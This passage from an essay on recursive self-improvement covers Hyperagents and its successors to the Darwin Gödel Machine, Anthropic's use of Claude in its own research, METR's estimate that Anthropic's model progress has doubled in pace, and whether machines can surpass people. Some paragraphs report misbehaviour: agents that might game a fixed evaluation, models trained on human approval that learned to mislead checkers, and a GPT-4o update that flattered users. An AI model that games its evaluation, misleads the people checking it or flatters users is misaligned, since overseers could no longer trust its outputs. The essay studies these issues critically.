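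The DGM is based on the assumption that a better coding agent is also better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is often not the case, and that an agent's current score is a poor predictor of how well its descendants will do. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* proposes rating an agent by the combined scores of its descendants, much as dairy farmers judge a bull by how much milk his daughters give. The name comes from the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants.

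This finding makes a rising benchmark score weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement, even in coding, where the two should be most closely linked. It is also a reason to keep low scorers in the archive, as is the harmful mutation that led to EQU in Avida.

Other successors change how the system learns from its archive. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how agents from different lineages attempted the same task and uses the differences to guide the next edit. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which an agent that writes code and an agent that reviews it evolve together.

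### Hyperagents

The DGM's assumption is much less plausible outside coding, because an agent that gets better at writing poetry will not necessarily get better at editing its own code. People also wrote the DGM's instructions for suggesting improvements, and the agents could not change them. Adding another program to improve those instructions would raise the question of what improves that program.

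In *Hyperagents* (first published in March 2026 and revised in November), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues put two agents into one editable program. The *task agent* does the task, and the *meta agent* can change any of the program's code, including its own. The first meta agent was very simple, and its main instruction was to modify any part of the code. The archive and the choice of parents worked much as in the DGM.

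The team tested the system on two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent read a paper on AI and predicted whether a leading conference had accepted it. In robot reward design, it wrote a scoring rule that another program used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on a robot that had to walk forward, but in the final test the robot had to raise its body as high as possible. Each version of the system ran five times for 100 iterations, and the table gives the median scores on the final tests.

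| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent cannot change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM that people adapted to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution that people wrote | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The best hyperagents usually wrote rules that made the robot jump, whereas agents from the adapted DGM often wrote rules that only made it stand tall. The difference in the two systems' scores was not statistically significant in either task, but the hyperagents did at least as well without anyone adapting them by hand. On the full Polyglot benchmark, their score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the DGM's.

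The meta agents also built tools for their own work. Some added a record of how each generation had scored, and some kept notes on which changes had failed and why. Others added a check for lopsided answers. One paper reviewer was accepting 99% of papers and judging only 49% correctly. After the check revealed this, further changes raised its accuracy to 63%.

### What the zero start means

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, which Zhang and colleagues call an "interface failure", not a lack of any ability to review papers. An agent that guessed at random in the right format would score about 0.5. Measured from there, the gain is about 0.2, and the final score is 0.08 above the existing reviewer's.

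The same problem affects the comparison with the weaker versions. An agent that scores exactly zero on a hundred yes-or-no questions almost certainly never gave usable answers. In the typical run, then, a meta agent that could not change itself failed to fix the answer format in 100 iterations. This is a real weakness in an improver, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent could have learned to judge papers.

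The robot scores give a clearer comparison. They started just above zero and reached 0.372 for hyperagents and 0.213 when the meta agent could not change. The formatting problem could still have slowed progress on the robot, because an agent that failed a short first test in either task received zero for the remaining practice tasks in both.

The paper-review score also measures only agreement with decisions conferences had already made. An agent could get better at predicting those decisions without getting better at recognising good research. Even a perfect score could not show that the agent judged papers better than the human reviewers.

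### Testing the improver separately

Zhang and colleagues used a test they call imp@50 to measure how much better a program had become at making improvements. They froze a meta agent and let it produce up to 50 new task agents for a given task. They picked the best one using a separate set of practice questions, then subtracted the starting agent's score on the final test from the chosen agent's.

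The researchers tested hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also transferred the task agent and the meta agent separately.

| Parts from the earlier runs | imp@50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Meta agents from the adapted DGM scored 0.0. Comparing the first and third rows is close to a swap test, because the old and new meta agents started with the same task agent and had the same number of iterations. The new meta agents were much better at improving it, even on a task they had not evolved for. This is some of the best evidence that a program has become better at improving programs.

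The starting score was again zero because of the format, and random guessing among the four possible grades would have scored about 0.25, so part of the 0.620 comes from learning to answer in the right format. The number of iterations also doesn't fully determine the amount of computing, because an evolved agent may call the language model more often in each iteration.

A longer experiment tested whether the advantage would last, this time letting the meta agents keep changing. After 200 iterations, systems that began with the transferred hyperagents scored 0.640 at grading, and systems that began from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier evolution seems to have provided a head start, but there is no clear evidence that it led to a higher final level. If improvement were compounding, the gap would probably widen.

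### What stayed fixed

Hyperagents can change more of themselves than the DGM can, but people still fixed much of the system.

| Part | DGM | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does the task | editable | editable |
| Code that makes changes | editable, except for the step that suggests them | editable |
| Choice of parents | fixed | fixed in the main runs |
| Language models | frozen | frozen |
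| Sets of tasks | fixed | fixed |
| Evaluation | fixed | fixed |

Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluation fixed partly for safety and partly to stop agents from gaming it. In a side experiment, they let the agents change how the system chose parents, starting from random choice. The agents soon reinvented well-known formulas for balancing good candidates against neglected ones. The agents' versions averaged 0.491 across the two tasks, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

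Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations. The team suggests that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be the cause, and says the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

The frozen model is another likely limit. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) used one frozen model to play text-based games, rewrite its own scaffold, and rewrite the code that guided the rewriting. The model's progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points in four sets of games. It did not rise in NLE, a version of the difficult dungeon game NetHack, where the model was too weak to earn useful feedback. A better scaffold can help a model use the abilities it has, but selection cannot favor one version over another if they all fail in the same way.

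The DGM paper suggests that agents could also retrain their own models, but leaves this for later because of the cost. AI companies use agents to help develop new models, but that process differs from the experiments described here.

### Evidence from other studies

Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems to see whether their tests matched their claims. Of the 90 that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not been used for selection. Only 22% tested the results of two or more reruns of the whole process, even though a single run may succeed by luck.

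Twenty-six studies claimed to have produced a better improver. Twenty-three of them reported some relevant comparison, but only four compared earlier and later improvers from the same starting point with a matched budget. For most of these systems, then, scores may have risen while the ability to improve stayed the same.

A series of successful changes doesn't guarantee progress on the real task. In one robotics study that Chen and colleagues describe, changes to the robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, yet the robot never completed the task it was meant to learn. Zhou cites another evaluation in which automatically rewriting scaffolds sometimes worked no better than the simpler method of using more computation for each answer.

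Two 2026 surveys reach similar conclusions. *What Improves, Who Drives It* stresses that producing stronger agents does not necessarily produce stronger ways of improving them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. It finds no proof yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement, and names the quality of feedback as one of the main constraints. For both the DGM and Hyperagents, people chose the tasks and scoring methods that provided this feedback.

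## How much of AI development AI now does itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents could rewrite the code around a language model, but the model itself stayed unchanged. AI companies build new models, and they now use their existing ones for much of the work. This is the largest improvement loop in which machines take part. A model helps a company's staff develop its successor, which then helps with the next one, but no model rewrites itself.

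Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this process at the company that makes the Claude models. In terms of the six contributions, the work at such a company divides roughly like this:

| Contribution | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Start | helps prepare training | decide whether to train a new model |
| Means | writes most of the code and runs experiments | obtain computing power and decide how to use it |
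| Goal | suggests next steps | choose the research directions |
| Material | writes some training problems | wrote most of the text and code that models learn from |
| Judgement | reviews code and grades results | write the scoring rules and decide which results to trust |
| Upkeep | finds and fixes software faults | pay for chips and electricity and maintain them |

### From writing code to choosing directions

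As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the company released a preview of its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

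METR's *Notes*, a series of updates from a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes a study of agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. At Anthropic, many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Claude also checks proposed changes before the company merges them, but human review has become a bottleneck because there is much more code to read.

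Claude is especially good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These figures depend on how inefficient the original code is, so they do not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

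In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched the weak model's performance, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

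Claude's ability to choose what to do next is harder to assess. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then had various models propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how each session ended, compared the proposals with the researcher's choice. It rated the best model's proposal better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' proposals better only about 20% of the time. The models are improving at spotting people's mistakes, which is a much easier test than matching their good decisions.

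Anthropic thinks people's remaining advantages over AI are choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends. These judgements determine which experiments are run, and therefore where most of the computing power goes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and 90% for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

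The company also still decides whether to train a new model. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, a choice that concerns competition and safety as much as research.

### How much faster the loop runs

METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

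| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

The figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

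METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that other factors played a large part in late 2025. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. New training methods can also speed up progress, whether people or AI invent them. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

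Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR's team found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The benchmark estimate is public, but readers must rely on METR's judgement for much of the explanation.

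In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, text redacted from the public version added that a twofold speedup was plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

### Asking the staff

Employee surveys give much larger numbers. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its best model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI was very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast.

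METR had criticised an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in February as evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and previous studies had shown that people struggle to estimate such effects accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, but thought the survey gave it little support.

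Experiments have problems too. METR (2026) ran an experiment that barred developers from using AI on some of their tasks. One participant admitted to leaving out tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If developers leave out the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment will underestimate how much it helps.

By October, Anthropic employees voting in informal polls put their speedup at about 12 times on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. This can be compatible with models improving only twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on the assessment, explains why:

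1. A model's capability depends on computing power as well as on better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast to make methods improve two to three times as fast.
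3. As researchers use up the easier ideas, they need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra's guess is about 10 times.

Cotra notes that 10 is close to the employees' figure of 12. But the first number comes from rough assumptions and the second from a show of hands, so their agreement only weakly supports either.

### When a loop accelerates, holds steady or fades

A faster pace this year does not show that the pace will go on rising. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by a METR researcher, adapted a standard model of innovation to work out when it would. If staff and computing power stay fixed, the simplest version is

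d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*ε*, with *ε* = *a* + *bk*

Here *A* is the efficiency of the company's methods. It doubles when the company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. The left side is the speed at which *A* rises, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *ε* is the strength of the feedback. When *A* rises by 1%, the left side rises by about *ε*%.

The feedback has two parts. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, *a*, which tends to be well below 1 because researchers find the easy improvements first. The second is the effect of more capable AI on research. A 1% rise in efficiency makes models *k*% more capable, and each 1% rise in capability speeds up research by *b*%.

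Suppose *A* starts at 1 and initially grows 50% a year, with *a* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.5. The three cases below differ only in *b*, which measures how much improvements in AI help research.

| | Fading | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| *ε* | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 | 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5 |
| Annual growth rate when *A* = 4 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Annual growth rate when *A* = 16 | 12.5% | 50% | 200% |
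| Years until *A* = 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Years until *A* = 16 | 12 | 5.5 | 3 |

In the fading case, AI keeps contributing to its own improvement and its methods keep getting better, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In the accelerating case, *A* reaches 64 after three and a half years and would reach infinity after four. No real quantity can become infinite, so *ε* would have to fall at some point, though a great deal could happen before it did.

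Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether the loop would sustain its own acceleration. They calculate that it would if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure since the launch of coding agents at about 9%, which would let the acceleration fade, but there are signs that the figure has been rising.

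METR's later finding of a doubled pace does not contradict this. The model describes what would happen if staff and computing power stayed fixed, whereas Anthropic has been adding to both. AI could also have raised the pace once without making it rise continually. Researchers would need to know how much the company's staff and computing power had grown, and how much its methods had improved, to tell these possibilities apart. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish such data.

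Even if AI speeds up its own development, the acceleration may not last. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only the first. Even if the first came to need no computing power, the total would only halve, and progress would stall until AI could improve the second as well. AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing a new kind of model. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but may pick only the apples that are easy to reach.

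Nobody knows how soon bottlenecks will limit AI's ability to speed up its own development. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from four AI companies to test whether a shortage of computing power would stop this feedback loop, but two versions of its model gave conflicting results. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

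### What the "self" is

The growth equation does not depend on who directs the work. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement means and doubts that models could carry on the process alone. Developers have trained models heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding and mathematics, so rising scores on those tasks may be weak evidence of the other abilities that research requires. Copies of one model also tend to converge on the same ideas, much as the unselected chains of mutations did in Gurkan and colleagues' experiment.

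Salvaggio's best evidence is a study in which agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they did not use feedback well or start again when an approach had clearly failed. This is strong evidence against the idea that today's models could run a laboratory by themselves, but much weaker evidence against METR's finding, because Anthropic's researchers can notice when an approach has failed.

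Part of the disagreement is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR (2026) points out that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI development, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or for a process that needs no people. Anthropic uses it to mean a process that needs no people, and acknowledges that it has not achieved this. Cunningham and colleagues observe that almost any technology would qualify under the broadest definition, since people have always used tools to make better tools.

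A single model does not improve itself, because its weights stay the same while it works on its successor. If the "self" is the whole company, staff and models together, it has become better at making improvements, and the people are part of what improves. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though some researchers had seen "signs of life".

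## Whether a machine that depends on people can surpass them

Even at a company where AI writes most of the code, people choose the research directions and pay for the chips. Critics infer from facts like these that machines cannot surpass people. In full, the argument is:

1. Machines depend on people.
2. Nothing can exceed what it depends on.
3. Machines therefore cannot exceed people.

The first statement is true in some way of every machine built so far, so the argument depends on the second, which might be called the ceiling premise. The idea goes back at least to Descartes, who argued in his *Meditations* (1641) that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect, as part of a proof that God exists.

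The ceiling premise is false as a general rule. Pupils overtake their teachers, and humans can play chess although they descend from single-celled organisms that could not. Those organisms were not the only source of human ability, because evolution also needed sunlight and an environment in which some variants did better than others. But this saves the premise only if the environment counts as part of the source. Machines have an environment too, so this version of the premise limits them to what people and the rest of the world can provide together, which may be far more than people can do.

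### A ceiling for each contribution

The premise could still hold for some kinds of dependence. Each of the six contributions would limit a machine in a different way:

| Contribution | Limit it could set | Is the limit at human ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | where the process begins | no |
| Means | how much the machine can store and how fast it can work | no |
| Goal | the best possible result for that goal | only if people already achieve it |
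| Material | what the examples contain | perhaps, if the machine only copies them |
| Judgement | the best work the judge can recognise | perhaps, if the judge is a person |
| Upkeep | how long the process can run | no |

A machine that depends on people for upkeep can still surpass them, just as a physicist who depends on farmers for food can know more physics than they do. Hardware limits what a program can do, as when no program in the BFF soup can exceed 64 bytes, but there is no reason for those limits to coincide with human ability. Whether a goal set by people keeps a machine from surpassing them depends on the task. A program cannot beat people at writing eight ones, because anyone can do that perfectly. It may have room to surpass them at Go, because nobody knows how well the game can be played.

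That leaves material and judgement as the contributions most likely to hold a machine at the human level.

### Ashby's chess machine and Bigelow's objection

In 1952 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked, in a journal article and at a Macy conference on control and communication in animals and machines, whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. Krippendorff explains in *Intelligence Amplification* that the machine can be no better than its designer if the designer lists all the good moves. Ashby's machine would instead try random variations in its play and keep those that led to better results.

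Julian Bigelow, the engineer who had led the building of the Princeton computer that Barricelli used, objected at the meeting that randomness adds no information. He was right about randomness. Suppose a position offers eight moves, only one of them wins, and the designer has no idea which. Identifying the winning move takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and a random number supplies none of them. Information theory states this exactly:

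I(*X*; *f*(*Y*, *R*)) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*)

Here *X* is the winning move, *Y* is everything the machine has observed, *R* is a random number unrelated to either, and *f* is any calculation. I(*X*; *Y*) is the number of bits that *Y* provides about *X*, and no calculation from *Y* and *R* can provide more.

The machine can gain information by playing a move and seeing the result, because this adds to *Y*. The first trial provides 0.54 bits on average, and after at most seven trials the machine has all three bits. The information comes entirely from the results, so the machine would do just as well trying the moves in a fixed order as in a random one.

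Variation supplies candidates, including some that the designer never considered, and selection brings in information about which ones are good. According to the introduction to Ashby's papers in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he similarly concluded that the true designer of such a machine is the combination of the person who built it and the environment that sends it information. In chess, that environment is the rules and the opponents.

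### How a small choice can direct a large one

Ashby developed the argument in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). He imagined a medieval engineer who says that no machine can multiply a man's power, because a machine never puts out more work than goes in. Yet a stoker can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal, because his small effort releases the coal's much larger energy. This is consistent with the conservation of energy.

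Ashby thought selection could work the same way. Someone deciding which of two plumbers to call makes a one-bit choice. A secretary who then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a choice of log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. Similarly, a person can choose a goal from a few alternatives and leave a machine to find one of the rare solutions that meet it.

Producing candidates is easy. Ashby calculated that a short equation takes 73 binary symbols to write, and that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if one reads their left and right turns as a code, produce that sequence more than 100,000 times a second. They also produce every false equation of the same length, which a mathematician would reject and the air does not.

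Ashby backed this up with a theorem about machines that keep changing until they satisfy a test. If such a machine settles down, it will have settled on a solution, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will ever settle, or show how soon. A machine with a thousand settings of a hundred values each has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. If it can test each setting separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which take little more than a day at one per second. The machine's chances of finding a solution therefore depend heavily on whether the test can reward partial success, as Avida's designers also found.

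Choosing the right goal may also be hard, and a machine that amplifies its designer's selection will amplify the effects of anything the designer leaves out. One of Ashby's examples of a goal is a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. A brutal police state might meet all three conditions.

### Von Neumann's threshold

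The mathematician John von Neumann considered whether machines could *build* something more complex than themselves. In lectures he gave in 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he observed that a machine tool is normally more complicated than the parts it makes. This suggests that machines building machines would produce simpler and simpler ones. Living things have done the opposite, so he designed a machine that could do it as well. It has three working parts and a description, much like a tape of instructions:

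- *A* builds any machine whose description it receives.
- *B* copies the description.
- *C* controls the other two and puts the copied description into the new machine.

If the description covers *A*, *B* and *C*, the machine builds another like itself. If it also covers another device *D*, the offspring has all its parent's parts plus *D*, and passes on *D* and any random changes in its description to its own offspring.

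Von Neumann concluded that machines below some threshold of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones. He admitted that his idea of complexity was vague, and he did not work out where the threshold lies.

His design refutes the claim that a product must be simpler than its maker. However, it does not explain where a useful *D* comes from, and if a person writes that description, the person can still be given the credit. A more complex machine is also not necessarily more capable. Turning complexity into ability requires selection, so contests between machines and people are better evidence of whether a machine can surpass them.

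### Checkers and Go

Arthur Samuel, who wrote that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, also wrote a program that learned to play checkers better than he did. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reports that the program needed only eight or ten hours of play to do so. One copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted the weights it gave to features of the board by comparing its score for a position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead. Its opponent, Beta, kept its weights fixed during each game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. When Alpha kept losing, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's scoring to get it unstuck.

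Samuel gave the program a list of 38 features, of which it used 16 at a time. It could swap one feature for another on the list, but it could not invent new ones, and he knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. He also fixed the value of having more pieces than the opponent, which gave the learning a direction. The program had surpassed Samuel, but the best players in the world still beat it easily.

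AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by self-play without any human games, went much further. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, by Silver and colleagues at DeepMind (2017), it trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself, then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. That version had beaten Lee, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in 2016. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and beat a later, stronger AlphaGo by 89 games to 11.

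The program did not play Lee himself, but it won 100–0 against the program that had beaten him, so it was almost certainly stronger than he was. But a machine can surpass people at a task on average and still fail in ways that a person would notice at once. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a top program that also learned by self-play, by using a trick that another program had found.

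In both games, people chose the task and the rules determined who won. Samuel and DeepMind's researchers didn't have to recognise a good move for their programs to find one.

### The mathematics of 2026

Board games have small, fixed rules, so a machine that surpasses people at them might not do so in a field where people have spent centuries looking for answers. Mathematics provided a test in May 2026, when a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had run the model on a collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and outside mathematicians checked the proof.

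Larger results followed in the autumn, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, posed by Christopher Sogge in 1991, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Roughly, the conjecture says that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than in the worst case. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (Yang, 2026), three mathematicians had proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019, and OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension, using a newly constructed differential equation. The company had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day.

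The next result is about how fast the work of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices must grow with *n*. The school method takes about *n*³ multiplications. Strassen's seven-multiplication method lowered the exponent to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81, and decades of further work lowered it to about 2.371. As Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, many researchers expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI's system proved in October that 9/4 is achievable and in November that nothing lower is. Doubling the size of large matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method and 4 if the exponent were 2.

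The proof that no lower exponent is possible is by contradiction. A faster method could repeatedly compress a network that tests whether the words in a list are all different, until the network was smaller than a separately proved minimum. Human researchers have re-proved the October result in several ways, and the proof checker Lean confirms the exponent.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says in effect how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a simple formula. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certifies it on four grounds:

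1. Experts in number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

These successes involved different amounts of human help. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results OpenAI released in early October came from a single prompt to a single agent. Alpöge, by contrast, worked with Claude for months. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he found the promising combination of ideas and guided Claude to the right setting, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

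| Result | Who chose the problem | What checked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Samuel | the rules of checkers |
| Go | DeepMind's researchers | the rules of Go |
| Unit distances | OpenAI, from a collection of Erdős problems | outside mathematicians |
| Local smoothing | Sogge posed it in 1991 | Lean |
| Matrix multiplication | mathematicians had worked on it since Strassen's 1969 result | Lean; people also re-proved the October half |
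| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann posed it; Alpöge pursued it with Claude | Lean, other proof checkers, and experts who vetted the statement |

People had posed all of these mathematical problems and failed to solve them. The models found proofs even though they depended on human text, hardware and money. The Riemann proof is partly Alpöge's achievement, so it is better evidence that a person with a machine can surpass everyone working without one. The single-prompt results come closer to testing the machine alone.

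### Learning from human examples

A program that only imitates people can outdo each of them if they make different mistakes. Suppose three chess players each find the right move 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A program that copies the majority is right 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648). But if all three learned the same wrong opening from the same book, the program will repeat their mistake.

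DeepMind's Go experiments show a limit of imitating people. Silver and colleagues trained a network similar to AlphaGo Zero's to predict human experts' moves. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn.

Shared human mistakes are therefore the best test of whether language models have the same limit. The answer 9/4 contradicted the expectation that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2. OpenAI's October announcement also included a disproof, formalised in Lean, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the claim that the time needed to solve some logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Hundreds of papers had assumed it was true. Quanta Magazine reports that AI also helped discover a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist.

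Training on human writing evidently does not limit a model to what the writers believed. Developers also train current models on tasks with checkable answers, so these results do not show what imitation alone could do. But a limit on pure imitation would be weak evidence of a limit on current models, because they also learn from results.

### Judges who cannot recognise better work

A machine trained on people's scores learns to produce what people score highly, which may be worse than the best it could do. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained language models with rewards based on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to check the answers. The models became no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a reading test and by 18.3% on a programming test. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew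 an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and later considered this part of the cause.

This is the best case for a human ceiling, but it puts the ceiling at what people can recognise, which may be far above what they can do themselves. Nobody had found a method of multiplying matrices with exponent 9/4 before OpenAI's proof, but within weeks Shpilka (2026) had written an account of it for other researchers, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

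People can also leave the checking to programs. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had to be sure that a short formal statement matched what Riemann meant, and programs checked the 17 million lines that followed. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. No human referee could have read them all, so if acceptance had required one to do so, the proof would have been useless, however good.

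### Fields without a cheap test

Most human work has no automatic checker like Lean. Wiener observed that ticktacktoe has a complete theory, while chess, checkers, war and business do not. Chess and checkers at least have rules that determine who wins, and a computer can test strategies by playing millions of games, but nobody can repeat a war that way.

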